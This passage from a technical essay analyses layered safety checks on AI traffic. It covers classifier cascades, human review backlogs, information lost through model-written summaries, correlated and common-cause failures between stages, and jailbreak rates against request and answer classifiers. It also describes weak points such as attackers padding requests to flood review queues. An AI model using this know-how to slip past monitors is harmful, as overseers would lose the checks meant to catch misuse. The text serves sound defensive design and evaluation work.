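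On attacks from unfamiliar sources, the neural model alone caught 97.5%, while the full pipeline caught only about 40%. Majhi and colleagues also write that 72% of these attacks never reached the neural model and that it recovered 397 of them, which is impossible. Their published scores fit a different reading, in which the middle classifier missed 2,307 of the 3,196 attacks and the full pipeline missed about 1,910, or 60%. The loss is severe either way, and in return the pipeline cost about half as much as running the neural model on every prompt. On attacks from familiar sources, the middle classifier and the neural model each caught about 96% when tested alone.

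Forwarding inputs with a wider range of scores helps. The pipeline caught about 31% of unfamiliar attacks when the classifier forwarded only inputs scoring between 0.45 and 0.55, compared with 40% for the wider range. Most of the missed attacks scored outside both ranges, so a classifier's confidence is a poor guide to which inputs it can safely clear.

### When human reviewers run out of time

Human review has a literal throughput limit, like a slow network link. Suppose the automatic stages flag 50,000 items a day and the reviewers can read 10,000. At least 80% of the flagged items then go unread, however skilled the reviewers are. If unread items go through, every harmful one among them is a miss. If the system holds them until someone has time, the harmless ones count as false alarms or face long delays, and the backlog grows by 40,000 items a day.

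Making the first stage more sensitive can reduce the number of harmful items that reviewers read. Suppose that 1,000 harmful items arrive each day, that 900 of them are among the 50,000 flags, and that unread items go through. Reviewers who pick flags at random read a fifth of them, including about 180 harmful items. If engineers lower the threshold and the first stage flags 100,000 items, 950 of them harmful, the reviewers read a tenth of the flags, including about 95 harmful items. The first stage's recall has risen from 90% to 95%, but the number of harmful items read has fallen by almost half. Reading the highest-scoring flags first avoids much of this loss, provided that harmful items tend to score high.

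A first stage can send many requests for closer examination and still miss most attacks. Kisielewicz and colleagues estimated daily volumes for a website with ten million requests, including 10,000 traversal attacks new to the first stage. ModernBERT would send 99,261 requests for closer examination and dismiss 6,509 of the attacks. Jev, used as the first stage, would send only 60,507 requests and dismiss 248 attacks, but it would also directly raise about 31,000 false alarms, compared with 2,700 for ModernBERT. If a person needed two minutes per request, even Jev's shorter queue would require about 250 people working eight-hour days.

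An attacker can also fill the queue on purpose. Kisielewicz and colleagues added about 3,000 characters of meaningless parameters to harmless requests, and Clef, a model from the internet company Cloudflare, flagged 97% of the padded requests for examination. A second stage that can handle ten requests per second keeps up with about 200 ordinary requests per second, because the first stage forwards one in twenty. About ten padded requests per second would use all of its capacity.

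OpenAI reserves human review for a small part of the traffic to GPT-5.6. Accounts that reach a set level of risk may receive a deeper automatic review, and in certain cases a person then looks at them. This keeps the queue for human review short, but the automatic review adds a stage to the escalation chain, and an account it wrongly clears may never reach a person.

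## What can a later stage detect if it sees only what earlier stages pass on?

In a relay chain, a later stage can detect harm only if the earlier stages pass on evidence of it. For example, if the human reviewer sees only the model judge's summary of each request, and the request about the neighbour's email account is summarised as "The user needs help logging in to an email account", even an excellent reviewer will approve it.

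### The data processing inequality

Let $C$ stand for whether a request is harmful, $X$ for the original request and $Z$ for the summary. The mutual information $I(C;X)$ is the number of bits that the request reveals, on average, about whether it is harmful. By the data processing inequality,

$$I(C;Z) \le I(C;X),$$

provided that $Z$ depends on $C$ only through $X$. The judge may write carelessly or make random mistakes, but it must not consult anything else that bears on the question, such as the user's account history. If the reviewer in turn sees nothing but the summary, the same inequality applies to the reviewer's verdict, which can contain no more information about harm than the summary does.

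The proof takes two lines. The information that the request and the summary give together can be split up in either order:

$$I(C;X,Z) = I(C;X) + I(C;Z \mid X) = I(C;Z) + I(C;X \mid Z).$$

The term $I(C;Z \mid X)$ is the information about $C$ that the summary would add for someone who already had the request. Under the condition it is zero, so $I(C;X) = I(C;Z) + I(C;X \mid Z)$. The last term cannot be negative, and it equals the information lost, which is what the original request would still reveal about $C$ to someone who had read the summary. A short summary loses no information about $C$ if everything it leaves out is irrelevant to harm.

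### From bits to recall and false alarms

A similar argument applies directly to error rates. Suppose a reviewer of summaries catches 60% of harmful requests with a false alarm rate of 2%. Someone with the original requests could summarise them in the same way, apply the reviewer's rule, and get the same two rates. So at any false alarm rate, the best reader of the originals catches at least as large a share of harmful requests as the best reader of the summaries. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) proves a general version of this inequality by showing that a person with the fuller view can always add the noise that produces the other person's view, then act as that person would.

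Building on work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, the statistician David Blackwell proved in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) that one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every decision if adding noise to the first could produce the second. He also proved the converse for cases with only two possibilities, such as harmful and harmless. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) shows that in these cases the comparison depends only on two kinds of error, which for a safety check are false alarms and misses.

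One can draw this comparison on a graph with the false alarm rate on one axis and recall on the other. Each rule a reviewer might follow is a point, and all the rules that a source of evidence allows form a region. Goela and Raginsky (2018), in *Channel Polarization through the Lens of Blackwell Measures*, derive from Blackwell's work that one source is at least as good as another exactly when its region contains the other's. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) points out that the first source then allows decisions at least as good as the second's, however one weighs misses against false alarms.

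Now suppose the judge's summaries remove every trace of harm from 30% of harmful requests. These summaries look just like the summaries of harmless requests, so the reviewer flags them exactly as often, at the false alarm rate $f$. Even if the reviewer catches all of the other 70%,

$$\text{recall} \le 0.7 + 0.3f.$$

With a false alarm rate of 2%, the reviewer's recall is at most 70.6%. To reach 90% recall, it would have to flag at least two-thirds of all harmless requests.

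"Every trace" is a strict condition, because a summary can be evidence of harm without mentioning any. Suppose all the altered requests arrive as "The user needs help logging in to an email account", and only 1% of harmless requests get that summary. A reviewer who flags it catches the missing 30% and adds one percentage point to the false alarm rate.

The number of bits alone does not determine how many harmful requests the reviewer can catch. We can compare the judge that omits harm with one that only labels each request "harmful" or "harmless" and mislabels 11% of each kind. We assume that half of the requests are harmful and that the originals leave no doubt about which.

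| What the reviewer sees | Information about harm | Highest recall at 2% false alarms | Highest recall at 11% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |
| Summaries that omit harm in 30% of harmful requests | 0.49 bits | 70.6% | 73.3% |
| Labels that are wrong 11% of the time | 0.50 bits | 16.2% | 89% |

The labels contain slightly more information than the summaries, but they are much worse for a reviewer who must keep false alarms rare. The label "harmful" is on 89% of harmful requests and 11% of harmless ones. A reviewer limited to a 2% false alarm rate can therefore flag only two in eleven of the requests with that label, which catches about 16% of harmful requests (two-elevenths of 89%). At a false alarm rate of 11%, the labels are better than the summaries. Neither source is better for every purpose, but the original requests are always at least as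 good as both.

The chain as a whole can do better than the reviewer if the judge can also block requests, but only if the judge blocks some of the requests whose summaries omit the harm. A judge that recognised the harm would probably have mentioned it, so the judge is likely to have misunderstood many of those requests. Both stages then miss the harm because of the judge's misunderstanding. An auditor who rereads only the summaries will not find these misses either. To measure how much detection is lost by using summaries, testers could have reviewers judge the same requests twice, once from the summaries and once from the originals.

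### Adding more readers

Adding reviewers who see only the same summary does not raise the limit on recall at a given false alarm rate. Whether a company uses five reviewers or fifty model judges, all their verdicts depend on that summary, so any rule for combining them is just another rule for classifying it. In the example, their joint recall is still at most 70.6% if their joint false alarm rate is 2%.

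*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) studies systems in which verifiers check an answer before it is accepted. It proves that verifiers reading the same evidence cannot make a more reliable decision than the best one that evidence allows, a limit it calls the "information ceiling". In one example, an answer has a 55% chance of being correct, and each verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. One acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 80/20, or 4, which raises the probability to 83%. If five verifiers accept the answer and their errors are independent, the probability rises to 99.9%. If the other four only repeat the first one's verdict, it stays at 83%.

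If verifiers are imperfect, a second one rereading the same signal may notice something the first overlooked, so Aksu's description of such verifiers as redundant is too strong. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, separates this gain from its limit. (In a Sybil attack, one participant pretends to be many.) Bara's "no-minting" result applies the data processing inequality to a group of reports. Together, the reports cannot contain more information about the truth than the evidence behind them. Up to that limit, further reports can extract more of that information.

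In Bara's model, several AI agents read one document and estimate a number. The document itself is off by an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and each agent adds a reading error with variance $\nu^2$. If the reading errors are independent, the average of $m$ reports has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\nu^2}{m}.$$

More readers shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. If the agents tend to misread the document in the same way, with a correlation of $\gamma$ between their reading errors, the variance is

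$$\sigma^2 + \nu^2\left(\gamma + \frac{1-\gamma}{m}\right),$$

and part of the reading error remains however many agents there are.

Bara measured these quantities with a small language model that read memos about invented companies and estimated their revenue, which averaged about 500. The error variances were about 2,519 for the memos and 5,108 for the readings, and the correlation between reading errors was 0.72. By the formula, the typical error (the standard deviation) is 87 for one report and 79 for the average of 32 reports on the same memo. If the reading errors had been independent, averaging 32 reports would have reduced it to 52.

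Treating the reports as independent made the system badly overconfident. Bara combined them into ranges that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. With one report per company, 94.0% of the ranges did, but with 32 reports on the same memo, only 26.3% did. When the method accounted for the shared memo, its ranges contained the true revenue 85% to 94% of the time. With 16 reports from 16 different memos, both methods' ranges contained it 92.7% of the time, so the number of reports alone did not cause the overconfidence.

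A later stage cannot reliably tell from the reports it receives whether they share a source. Suppose two reports, each correct 70% of the time, agree on a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely beforehand. Their answer is 70% likely to be right if the second report is a copy of the first and 84.5% likely if their errors are independent, but the reports look the same in both cases. Similar wording is also a poor clue. Bara tested a method that groups reports by the similarity of their text. Changing how the reports presented the evidence changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the true number of sources changed it by only 0.04. Designers of a chain of checks therefore need to record what each stage read, because agreement between five judges is much weaker evidence if all five read the same summary.

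### Human feedback as a relay chain

Cao uses the data processing inequality to limit what AI systems can learn from human feedback. In the two-link model from the first section, which runs from values to judgments to feedback, let $K$ be the limit set by the narrower link, in bits per piece of feedback on average. Suppose a learner has to work out which of $M$ equally likely things a person wants. By Fano's inequality, a standard result that turns missing information into a minimum error rate, the learner is wrong at least this often:

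$$1 - \frac{K+1}{\log_2 M}.$$

If there are 1,024 possibilities, which take 10 bits to tell apart, and the capacity is 4 bits, the learner picks the wrong one at least half the time. The formula does not include the number of training examples, so Cao concludes that adding labels cannot overcome the limit while the capacity and the complexity of people's values stay the same.

This conclusion assumes that every example concerns a new target. A thousand labels then provide up to 4 bits about each of a thousand different wishes, and the information about any one wish does not accumulate. But people's values persist, and many labels can concern the same value. Three independent judgments of the same target could provide up to 12 bits, and the formula would then set no minimum error rate.

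Repeated labels help less if they all express one judgment, because they can recover only the information that judgment contains. Suppose the judgment contains 4 bits about what the person wants, but each label can convey only 2. A second label might recover the other 2 bits, but even a hundred labels could not provide more than 4 in total.

Cao's learner also sees only the feedback and some public context. A language model has usually been trained on a great deal of human writing before it receives any feedback. That writing may already provide evidence that some of the 1,024 possibilities are much more likely than others, which would make the task easier than the formula assumes. Cao leaves measuring the capacities to future work, so we don't know how tight the limit is in practice.

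### Reading the answer with the request

A stage can also miss evidence because it sees only part of an exchange. The answer "Yes, that dose is safe" might be correct or dangerous, depending on the question. If one classifier checks the question and another checks the answer, each decides from only part of the evidence. Both verdicts are computed from the same exchange, so by the data processing inequality, the best possible classifier that sees the whole exchange does at least as well as any such pair.

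Cunningham and colleagues tested both arrangements before developing the cascade described in the previous section. The older system had separate classifiers for requests and answers, and the newer one had a single classifier that read each answer together with its request. The researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection, and paid testers to look for jailbreaks.

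| System | Test queries | Serious jailbreaks | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 |

The rate fell by more than half when the classifier saw the whole exchange. Jailbreaks that worked on all eight test questions also seemed harder to find. Testers found four against the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the single classifier, after 100 hours.

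These results fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. If both systems had the same underlying jailbreak rate, the single classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 jailbreaks by chance about a quarter of the time. Some of the improvement may also come from model size. The classifier that read whole exchanges was a larger model than the one that read only answers, which made the new system about 50% more expensive. The two systems also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues do not think this affected the comparison much.

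### Why a summary can still help

Engineers often get better results by processing data before classifying it, and this is consistent with the data processing inequality. Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* that processing cannot help the best possible classifier, which uses the exact probabilities of everything it might receive. But a real classifier has to learn from a limited number of examples, and processing can make the learning easier.

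Their main example has two classes of data points, each described by many numbers. The classifier averages its training examples for each class and assigns a new point to the class with the nearer average. The processing step reduces the count of numbers per point but keeps everything that separates the classes, so it removes only noise. Turgeman and Tirer derive an approximate formula for the error rate. For one degree of separation between the classes, and a reduction from 2,000 numbers to 1,000, it gives these results:

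| Training examples per class | Error rate without processing | Error rate with processing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.1% | 20.2% |
| 10,000 | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| No limit | 6.7% | 6.7% |

When the two classes have the same number of training examples, the formula gives a lower error rate with processing than without it for any finite number of examples. The researchers saw a similar pattern with real images when one neural network removed noise from small photographs before another classified them. The benefit was largest with a moderate number of training examples and shrank as the number grew further.

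A human reviewer is a limited reader too. The argument that fuller evidence is never worse assumes that someone with the original could produce the summary and then judge it, which a reviewer with two minutes and a forty-page conversation cannot do. Van Rooyen shows that the inequality still holds under some restrictions on how people may decide, such as fairness rules, but leaves limits on computation to future work. A reviewer this short of time might catch 50% of harmful requests from the originals and 65% from the summaries. The summaries would then be better, although no amount of training or extra time could raise recall from them above 70.6% at a false alarm rate of 2%.

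A reviewer may also learn more from a summary than from the original. Bara warns that a model instructed only to paraphrase may correct or supplement a text from what it learned in training. For example, the summariser may explain an obscure code word that the reviewer would not have recognised.

Giving the reviewer both the summary and the original keeps these advantages and removes the limit, but only if the reviewer reads the original. If reviewers open the original only when the summary looks suspicious, the summary becomes the first stage of an escalation chain. If they also open a random 10% of the originals behind innocent-looking summaries, they can catch at most 73% of harmful requests, which is the 70% whose summaries still show the harm plus a tenth of the other 30%.

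## What changes when stages fail together?

If two stages tend to miss the same harmful requests, a blocking chain lets through more of them than the **independence estimate**, which is the product of the stages' miss rates. The best-stage limit still holds because it does not depend on independence. But a limit computed from test results can be too low if an event that never happened during testing disables every stage at once, since all the stages then have higher miss rates in use than in the test.

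### From correlation to the joint miss rate

Suppose testers run two stages on the same harmful requests and record a 1 for every miss and a 0 for every catch. The correlation between the two columns of numbers is the **miss correlation**, $r$. It is zero if the misses are independent and positive if the stages tend to miss the same requests. If the stages have miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, their **joint miss rate**, the share of harmful requests that both miss, is

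$$m_1m_2 + r\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

Eslamimehr gives this formula for a pair of misuse detectors. It rearranges the definition of correlation, so it holds exactly for any two stages. The first term is the estimate if the stages fail independently, and the second corrects for correlation between their failures.

For two stages that each miss 10%, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 1% + 9% × $r$. That is 1% at $r=0$, 4.6% at $r=0.4$ and 10% at $r=1$, where the second stage catches nothing that the first missed. The lowest possible correlation for this pair is −0.11, when the stages never miss the same request.

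A small correlation between failures increases the joint miss rate by the largest factor when each stage rarely misses. Two stages that each miss 1% of cases would jointly miss 0.01% if their failures were independent. With a correlation of 0.1, they jointly miss 0.11%, about eleven times as many.

When the miss rates differ, $r$ cannot reach 1, because the weaker stage misses some cases that the better one catches. If one stage misses 10% and the other 0.5%, the highest possible correlation is 0.21. At that point the weaker stage misses everything the better one misses, so it adds no protection. A tester who took 0.21 for a weak correlation would wrongly conclude that the weaker stage does add protection.

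The correlation also has to be measured on harmful requests alone. Two stages might each have 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, with errors that are independent among harmful requests and among harmless ones. On a test set that is half harmful, their flags would still have a correlation of 0.72, because both stages flag most harmful requests and few harmless ones.

With three or more stages, the correlation between each pair is not enough to determine how often all of them miss. If three stages each miss 10% and every pair is uncorrelated, all three could miss anywhere from zero to 1% together, while the independence estimate is 0.1%. Narrowing that range requires either a count of the triple misses or some account of why the stages miss the same things.

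### Items that are hard for every stage

Stages can miss the same items even if separate teams build them without sharing data, code or advice, because some items are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what this means for critical software such as flight controls. To guard against bugs, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer takes a majority vote on their outputs. Engineers had hoped the programs would fail independently. An earlier model had added a correlation factor, but Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single number could describe how programs fail together, and started with the difficulty of each input.

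Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all the programs that programmers might write for the job that fail on input $x$. If two teams' programs are independent random draws from this population, both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs gives

$$E[\theta^2] = \big(E[\theta]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the independence estimate. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. So programs that fail independently on each particular input can still fail together more often overall than the independence estimate predicts. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins in one of two settings, chosen at random. In one setting each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and in the other 60%. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected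 if they were independent.

The reasoning carries over to safety checks if we replace inputs with harmful requests and programs with stages. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy, and any stage misses an easy one with probability 2%. The other 10% are hard, perhaps because the user has disguised them, and any stage misses a hard one with probability 80%. Each stage then misses 9.8% overall. Two stages that are independent on each request jointly miss

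$$0.9 \times 0.02^2 + 0.1 \times 0.8^2 = 6.4\%,$$

while the independence estimate is about 1%. The reason is that a miss is evidence of a hard request. Once the first stage has missed a request, there is an 82% chance that it is one of the hard ones, so the second stage misses it 66% of the time instead of 9.8%.

Adding more stages of the same kind lowers the joint miss rate slowly. Three stages together miss 5.1%, five miss 3.3% and ten miss 1.1%. Two stages would miss about as much as those ten if their failures were independent.

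Eckhardt and Lee found a similar gap in an example with much milder differences in difficulty. On about 99% of inputs, no program failed, and even on the hardest inputs only a tenth of the programs did. The average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the varying difficulty, it took seventeen programs to reach that rate. Eckhardt and Lee had to assume the pattern of difficulty because nobody had the data to estimate it.

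*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Majority votes of three versions were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions, but some of the three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

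The equation describes the average over all pairs of classifiers that teams might have built, but a company runs one particular pair. That pair might have no misses in common, even if most such pairs share many. The model gives a reason to expect positive correlation from similar stages, but only counting a given pair's joint misses can show how strong the correlation is. Littlewood and colleagues similarly conclude that if two software programs each fail once in a thousand uses, one cannot assume that they fail together only once in a million.

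The correlation between the two stages' failures depends on the share of harmful requests that are hard. It is 0.62 in the example, where that share is 10%, but would be 0.22 if the share were 1%. On a test set made up entirely of hard requests, it would be zero, although 64% of the requests would get past both stages.

### Stages with different weaknesses

If all stages find the same requests hard, one remedy is to build them in ways that make different requests hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods, for example in different programming languages. Each method now has its own difficulty function, and a program built by method $A$ and one built by method $B$ fail together with probability

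$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

The variance has become a covariance, which is negative when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The pair then does better than the independence estimate.

A pattern filter and a model judge could be such a pair. In the following example, half of the harmful requests contain known code words and the other half are paraphrases that avoid them.

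| Share missed | Requests with code words | Paraphrases | All harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Judge | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Both the filter and the judge | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Both of two separately built filters | 0.04% | 3.24% | 1.64% |

The filter and the judge have a miss correlation of −0.07 and jointly miss about a third as much as they would if their misses were independent. Two filters jointly miss more than four times as much as the filter and judge do, although every stage in the table has the same overall miss rate.

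The numbers are invented, and Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between methods from two experiments. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative in the other experiment, which used deliberately planted errors and which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. A developer who wrongly assumed negative correlation could treat the independence estimate as a safe upper limit and so underestimate the chance of joint failure.

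Combining different methods can help even when their failures aren't negatively correlated. Because $2\theta_A\theta_B$ is never more than $\theta_A^2+\theta_B^2$, the joint miss rate of a filter and a judge is at most the average of the joint miss rates for two filters and for two judges. Littlewood and Miller also proved that, other things being equal, a system that needs only one of its versions to work does best when it uses every available method and spreads the versions across them as evenly as possible. With three methods and five versions, for example, a two–two–one split is better than three–one–one.

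The condition "other things being equal" matters because an unusual method may also be a bad one. Suppose a cheaper model replaces the judge in the table and misses 50% of the requests with code words and 20% of the paraphrases. Its weaknesses are still the opposite of the filter's, so the correlation is still negative, but the pair jointly misses 2.3%, more than the 1.64% for two filters. This is only a reason not to use the cheaper model in place of a second filter. Adding it to the two filters could not raise the miss rate of a blocking chain.

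### When one event disables every stage

Shared difficulty reaches its extreme when some harmful items get past every stage with certainty. A **common cause** is one event or shared property that makes several stages fail at once. If a share $g$ of harmful items arrives while a common cause has disabled every stage, and the chain misses a share $m$ of the rest, then its joint miss rate is

$$g + (1-g)\,m.$$

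Consider three stages that missed 10%, 5% and 0.5% of harmful requests in tests under normal operation. The best-stage limit from these tests is 0.5%, and the independence estimate is 0.0025%. If $g$ is 1%, the chain misses just over 1% in use even if the stages are independent in normal operation. That is about twice the best-stage limit and 400 times the independence estimate. If the stages' ordinary misses are nested, the chain's miss rate rises to about 1.5%.

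The best-stage limit still holds if each stage's miss rate includes the periods when everything is down. Measured this way, the three stages miss 10.9%, 5.95% and 1.5% of harmful requests, and the chain misses no more than 1.5%. Multiplying these rates as if the stages failed independently still gives the wrong answer, about 0.01%, which is a hundredth of what gets through.

Eslamimehr derives the formula as an upper limit, because some stages may keep working during the event, and draws a practical consequence from it. Suppose a company wants to certify that at most 0.1% of harmful requests get through. If all it knows about the common cause is that $g$ could be as high as 1%, it can't do this by improving individual stages or adding more that the same event would disable. It has to reduce $g$, for instance by using different vendors or training data.

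Eslamimehr lists training data, base models, policy categories and infrastructure as things stages may share. The list is a general warning and isn't based on documented incidents, but each item could plausibly cause stages to fail together.

Shared infrastructure is the plainest example of stages failing together. Many systems need a rule for what happens when a check does not respond in time. If the gateway lets the request through, which engineers call failing open, and all the checks run on the same cloud service, an outage of that service lets every request through unchecked. The gateway could instead block every request until the checks return, which would stop any harmful requests during the outage but also all the harmless ones.

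A shared policy text can cause a failure that no outage monitor would detect. Suppose a company's written policy does not mention a new kind of investment fraud. The people who label the classifier's training data follow the policy, the model judge has it in its instructions, and the human reviewers learned it in training. All three stages let the fraud through while doing what the policy requires. If testers use the same policy to decide which test items are harmful, they will label the fraud harmless and record no misses.

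A shared base model is usually a partial common cause of failure. A classifier and a judge adapted from the same language model may both misread a slang term the model never learned, but a pattern list could still catch it. Different instructions or further training might also lead either the classifier or the judge to catch what the other misses. In that case, the shared model makes their misses more correlated but does not make the whole chain fail.

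Copies of the same program do not always fail together. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. The second copy kept the system going in 82% of software failures, since many bugs appear only when a machine is in a particular state, and the two machines were rarely in the same state. In a separate experiment, researchers slightly altered an input that had made a program fail and ran the program again. It failed again between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. A safety check might likewise catch more harmful requests if it read both a request and a reworded copy, but how many more would depend on its blind spot.

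It is easy to underestimate $g$ for two reasons. First, it is a share of harmful items, not of time. An outage of nine hours a year is 0.1% of the time, but if harmful requests arrived at ten times their usual rate during those hours, $g$ would be about 1%. Second, a large test doesn't necessarily test the common cause. Ten thousand requests sent in one afternoon test the stages ten thousand times, but they amount to only one check of whether the cloud service is up. To establish with 95% confidence that the service is down less than 1% of the time, it would take about 300 checks at separate, randomly chosen times, all without a failure.

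### The beta factor

Engineers in the nuclear, railway and process industries have a standard way to allow for common causes. The **beta factor**, $\beta$, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from causes that also disable its backups. If two similar components each fail with a small probability $m$, both fail with a probability of about

$$\beta m + \big((1-\beta)m\big)^2.$$

With $m = 1\%$ and $\beta = 10\%$, the result is 0.108%, nearly all of it from the first term. Assuming independence would give 0.01%. For two equally good stages with low miss rates, the beta factor nearly equals the miss correlation, which is 0.099 here.

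IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, gives engineers a checklist for estimating $\beta$ when they have too few failures to measure it. They answer questions about the system's design, implementation and operation, and the total score determines the estimate. The questions rest on expert judgement about industrial equipment, so the resulting values provide little information about language models.

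A single beta factor suits redundant components that are much alike, such as two pumps of the same model, but the stages in a chain of AI checks can have very different miss rates. In the three-stage example, the same common cause accounts for 9% of the first stage's misses in use, 17% of the second's and 67% of the third's. If engineers improved the third stage until it missed only 0.1% in normal operation, its beta factor would rise to 91%, although the common cause had not changed. An engineer who multiplied the old $\beta$ by the new, lower miss rate would wrongly conclude that the common cause had become less of a threat. Estimating $g$ directly is safer for stages that differ this much.

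### Why escalation chains gain from shared misses

Overlapping misses help an escalation chain, as the earlier example of nested misses showed, and the correlation formula gives the size of the gain. Two stages with 90% recall have a joint recall of

$$0.81 + 0.09\,r,$$

which is 81% if their misses are independent and 90% if they always miss together. The correlation is the same $r$ as before, because two stages' flags are exactly as correlated as their misses.

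In the shared-difficulty example, each of the two stages has a recall of 90.2%. As a blocking chain, they catch 93.6% of harmful requests, while the independence estimate is 99.0%. As an escalation chain, they catch 86.8%, while the independence estimate is 81.4%. The estimate is off by 5.5 percentage points in both cases, which equals the variance of the difficulty, but it is too high for the blocking chain and too low for the escalation chain.

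Outages follow the same pattern. If two stages must both flag an item and each is down 1% of the time, outages at different times make the chain miss 2% of harmful items. Simultaneous outages make it miss only 1%. Running both stages on one cloud service is therefore less risky in an escalation chain than in a blocking chain, although the escalation chain still catches nothing while the service is down.

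Stages that share their misses often share their false alarms too, and shared false alarms raise the escalation chain's overall false alarm rate. In the next table, both stages have 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, and the same correlation applies to misses and false alarms.

| | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.4$ | $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking chain, harmful requests missed | 1% | 4.6% | 10% |
| Blocking chain, harmless requests stopped | 9.75% | 7.85% | 5% |
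| Escalation chain, harmful requests missed | 19% | 15.4% | 10% |
| Escalation chain, harmless requests stopped | 0.25% | 2.15% | 5% |

In the last column the two chains are identical, and neither does better than a single stage. At $r=0.4$ the escalation chain gains a few points of recall, but it stops more than eight times as many harmless requests as it would with independent stages. Companies often add the second stage to get rid of false alarms, so this may be a bad trade-off.

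Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe this loss for AI agents that test computer systems for weaknesses. When such an agent attacks a language model, an automatic scorer decides whether the attack succeeded, and a second scorer can check the first. As with Aksu's verifiers, each independent positive verdict multiplies the odds. The multiplier here is the likelihood ratio, which is the recall divided by the false alarm rate. For the stages in the table, one flag multiplies the odds of harm by 18, and two independent flags multiply them by 324. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the probability that a request is harmful is 1.8% after one flag and 24% after two independent flags.

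Noumi and colleagues write that the two stages collapse to one once their errors correlate. That happens only when the correlation is complete, but most of the benefit of a second stage is lost at much lower correlations. At $r=0.4$ the combined ratio is 39. The designer of an escalation chain ideally wants two stages that miss the same harmful requests but raise false alarms on different harmless ones. In a blocking chain, the stages should ideally miss different harmful requests but raise false alarms on the same harmless ones. Testers should therefore measure the two correlations separately instead of reporting a single figure for the stages' similarity.

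Majority votes fit neither pattern, because adding checks can first lower the miss rate and then raise it. With the easy and hard requests from the earlier example, one check misses 9.8% of harmful requests, a vote of three misses 9.1% and a vote of five misses 9.4%. With more checks, the miss rate approaches 10%, because most checks miss each hard request and outvote the few that catch it. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in software, where adding programs beyond an optimal number can make the vote less reliable.

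Littlewood and colleagues add that using different methods can make a two-out-of-three vote worse. Suppose three rare kinds of request each make up 5% of harmful requests, and each of three checks misses a different two of these kinds. Each check then misses 10% of harmful requests. Because two checks miss each kind, the vote misses all three kinds, or 15%. A vote among three copies of one check would miss only 10%. If the three different checks instead formed a chain in which any one of them could block a request, they would miss none of these requests.

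## Do AI checks miss the same test cases?

Language models that act as judges miss many of the same test cases, even when different companies make them. A pattern filter and a model judge share far fewer misses, at least when nobody is designing inputs to get past both. Most of the direct evidence comes from one study of AI agents. Further evidence comes from OpenAI's recall figures and from experiments on computer programs, where researchers have studied the question for much longer.

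### Programs that failed together

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the experiment with 27 programs mentioned in the previous section. Students at two American universities wrote the programs, which decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. In the main test, the researchers ran each program on a million random cases and compared its 241 results per case with those of a reference program.

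The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But there were 1,255 cases on which at least two programs failed. Based on their individual failure rates, we would expect only about 126 such cases if the programs failed independently.

Programs with the same mistake did not always fail on the same test cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but can cause errors on a computer with limited precision. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but only eight cases made more than one of them fail. Another mistake, overlooking one of the ways in which three points can lie on a line, made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on all 37 of the cases that the second did. Reading the code would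 not have revealed how much the failures overlapped, so the researchers had to count them.

The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent the method of running several versions, and three of his former students argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which only one pair among 82 early faults was identical. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson objected that their critics should not have counted identical faults, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that their critics had tested for independence. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, that reached the same conclusion as theirs. Knight and Leveson claimed only that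 failures were not independent for this one problem, and that nobody should therefore calculate reliability as if they were.

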